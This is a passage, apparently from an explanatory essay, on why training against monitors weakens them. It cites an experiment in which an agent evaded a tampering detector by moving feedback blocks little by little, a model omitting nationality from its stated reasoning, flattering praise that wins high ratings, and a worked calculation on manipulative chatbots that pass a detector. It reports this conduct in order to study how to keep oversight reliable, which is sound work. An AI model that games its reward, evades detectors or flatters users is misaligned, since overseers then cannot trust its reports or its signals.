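That recommender had to do well on several measures at once, which helps only if the measures fail in different circumstances. A user who believes false praise for his business plan will smile, give a high rating and say in a survey that the advice was useful. Combining these three measures makes the mistaken conclusion that the advice was good look better supported. Adding the company's accounts from a year later would help more, because the praise can't improve them.

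### Keeping the warning out of the reward

The simplest remedy is to leave some reactions, such as angry voices, cancelled subscriptions and messages of regret, out of training and use them only to find problems. Because the system isn't rewarded for avoiding these reactions, training gives it no particular incentive to suppress them, and they remain about as reliable a sign of problems as they were before.

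Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect when an agent was pushing the feedback blocks. When they tested it on an agent that had never trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with the detector's output added to the reward as a penalty, and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The new agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being stopped. It tampered about as often as an agent trained without a detector. The detector would have remained accurate if the team had kept it out of training.

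Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist a weak antibiotic. They discovered by accident that their loan experiment is poor evidence for this. In one run they reversed the penalty, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still left nationality out. The model probably tended to leave it out before the experiment began.

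Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system. This works if developers stop when the detector flags the system. If they instead keep adjusting the system until it is no longer flagged, they are in effect optimising it to pass the detector.

A team that keeps producing new chatbots until one passes a manipulation detector will eventually get a pass, but the chance that the passing chatbot is manipulative depends on how often the team's methods produce manipulative ones. Suppose the detector catches 90% of manipulative chatbots and never flags an honest one. If 200 of 1,000 candidates are manipulative, 20 of them pass along with the 800 honest ones, so about 2% of the chatbots that pass are manipulative. If the reward strongly favours manipulation and 990 of the 1,000 are manipulative, 99 of them pass along with the 10 honest ones, so about 91% of the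 chatbots that pass are manipulative, even though the detector is just as accurate.

This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. If developers use the failures to decide what to change, they may find the detector's blind spots sooner. But choosing among a dozen versions puts far less pressure on a detector than millions of training steps do, so its warnings can stay useful after developers have acted on some of them. Developers can help keep them reliable by recording how many versions have failed and by correcting the cause of a failure, such as too much weight on users' approval, before testing again.

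Training can still affect a signal that is left out of the reward. A chatbot trained to win thumbs-ups will probably also learn to make users sound cheerful, even if their tone of voice isn't part of the reward. Users' cheerfulness is then weak evidence that the chatbot is honest, though there is still good reason to read the conversation when a user sounds angry.
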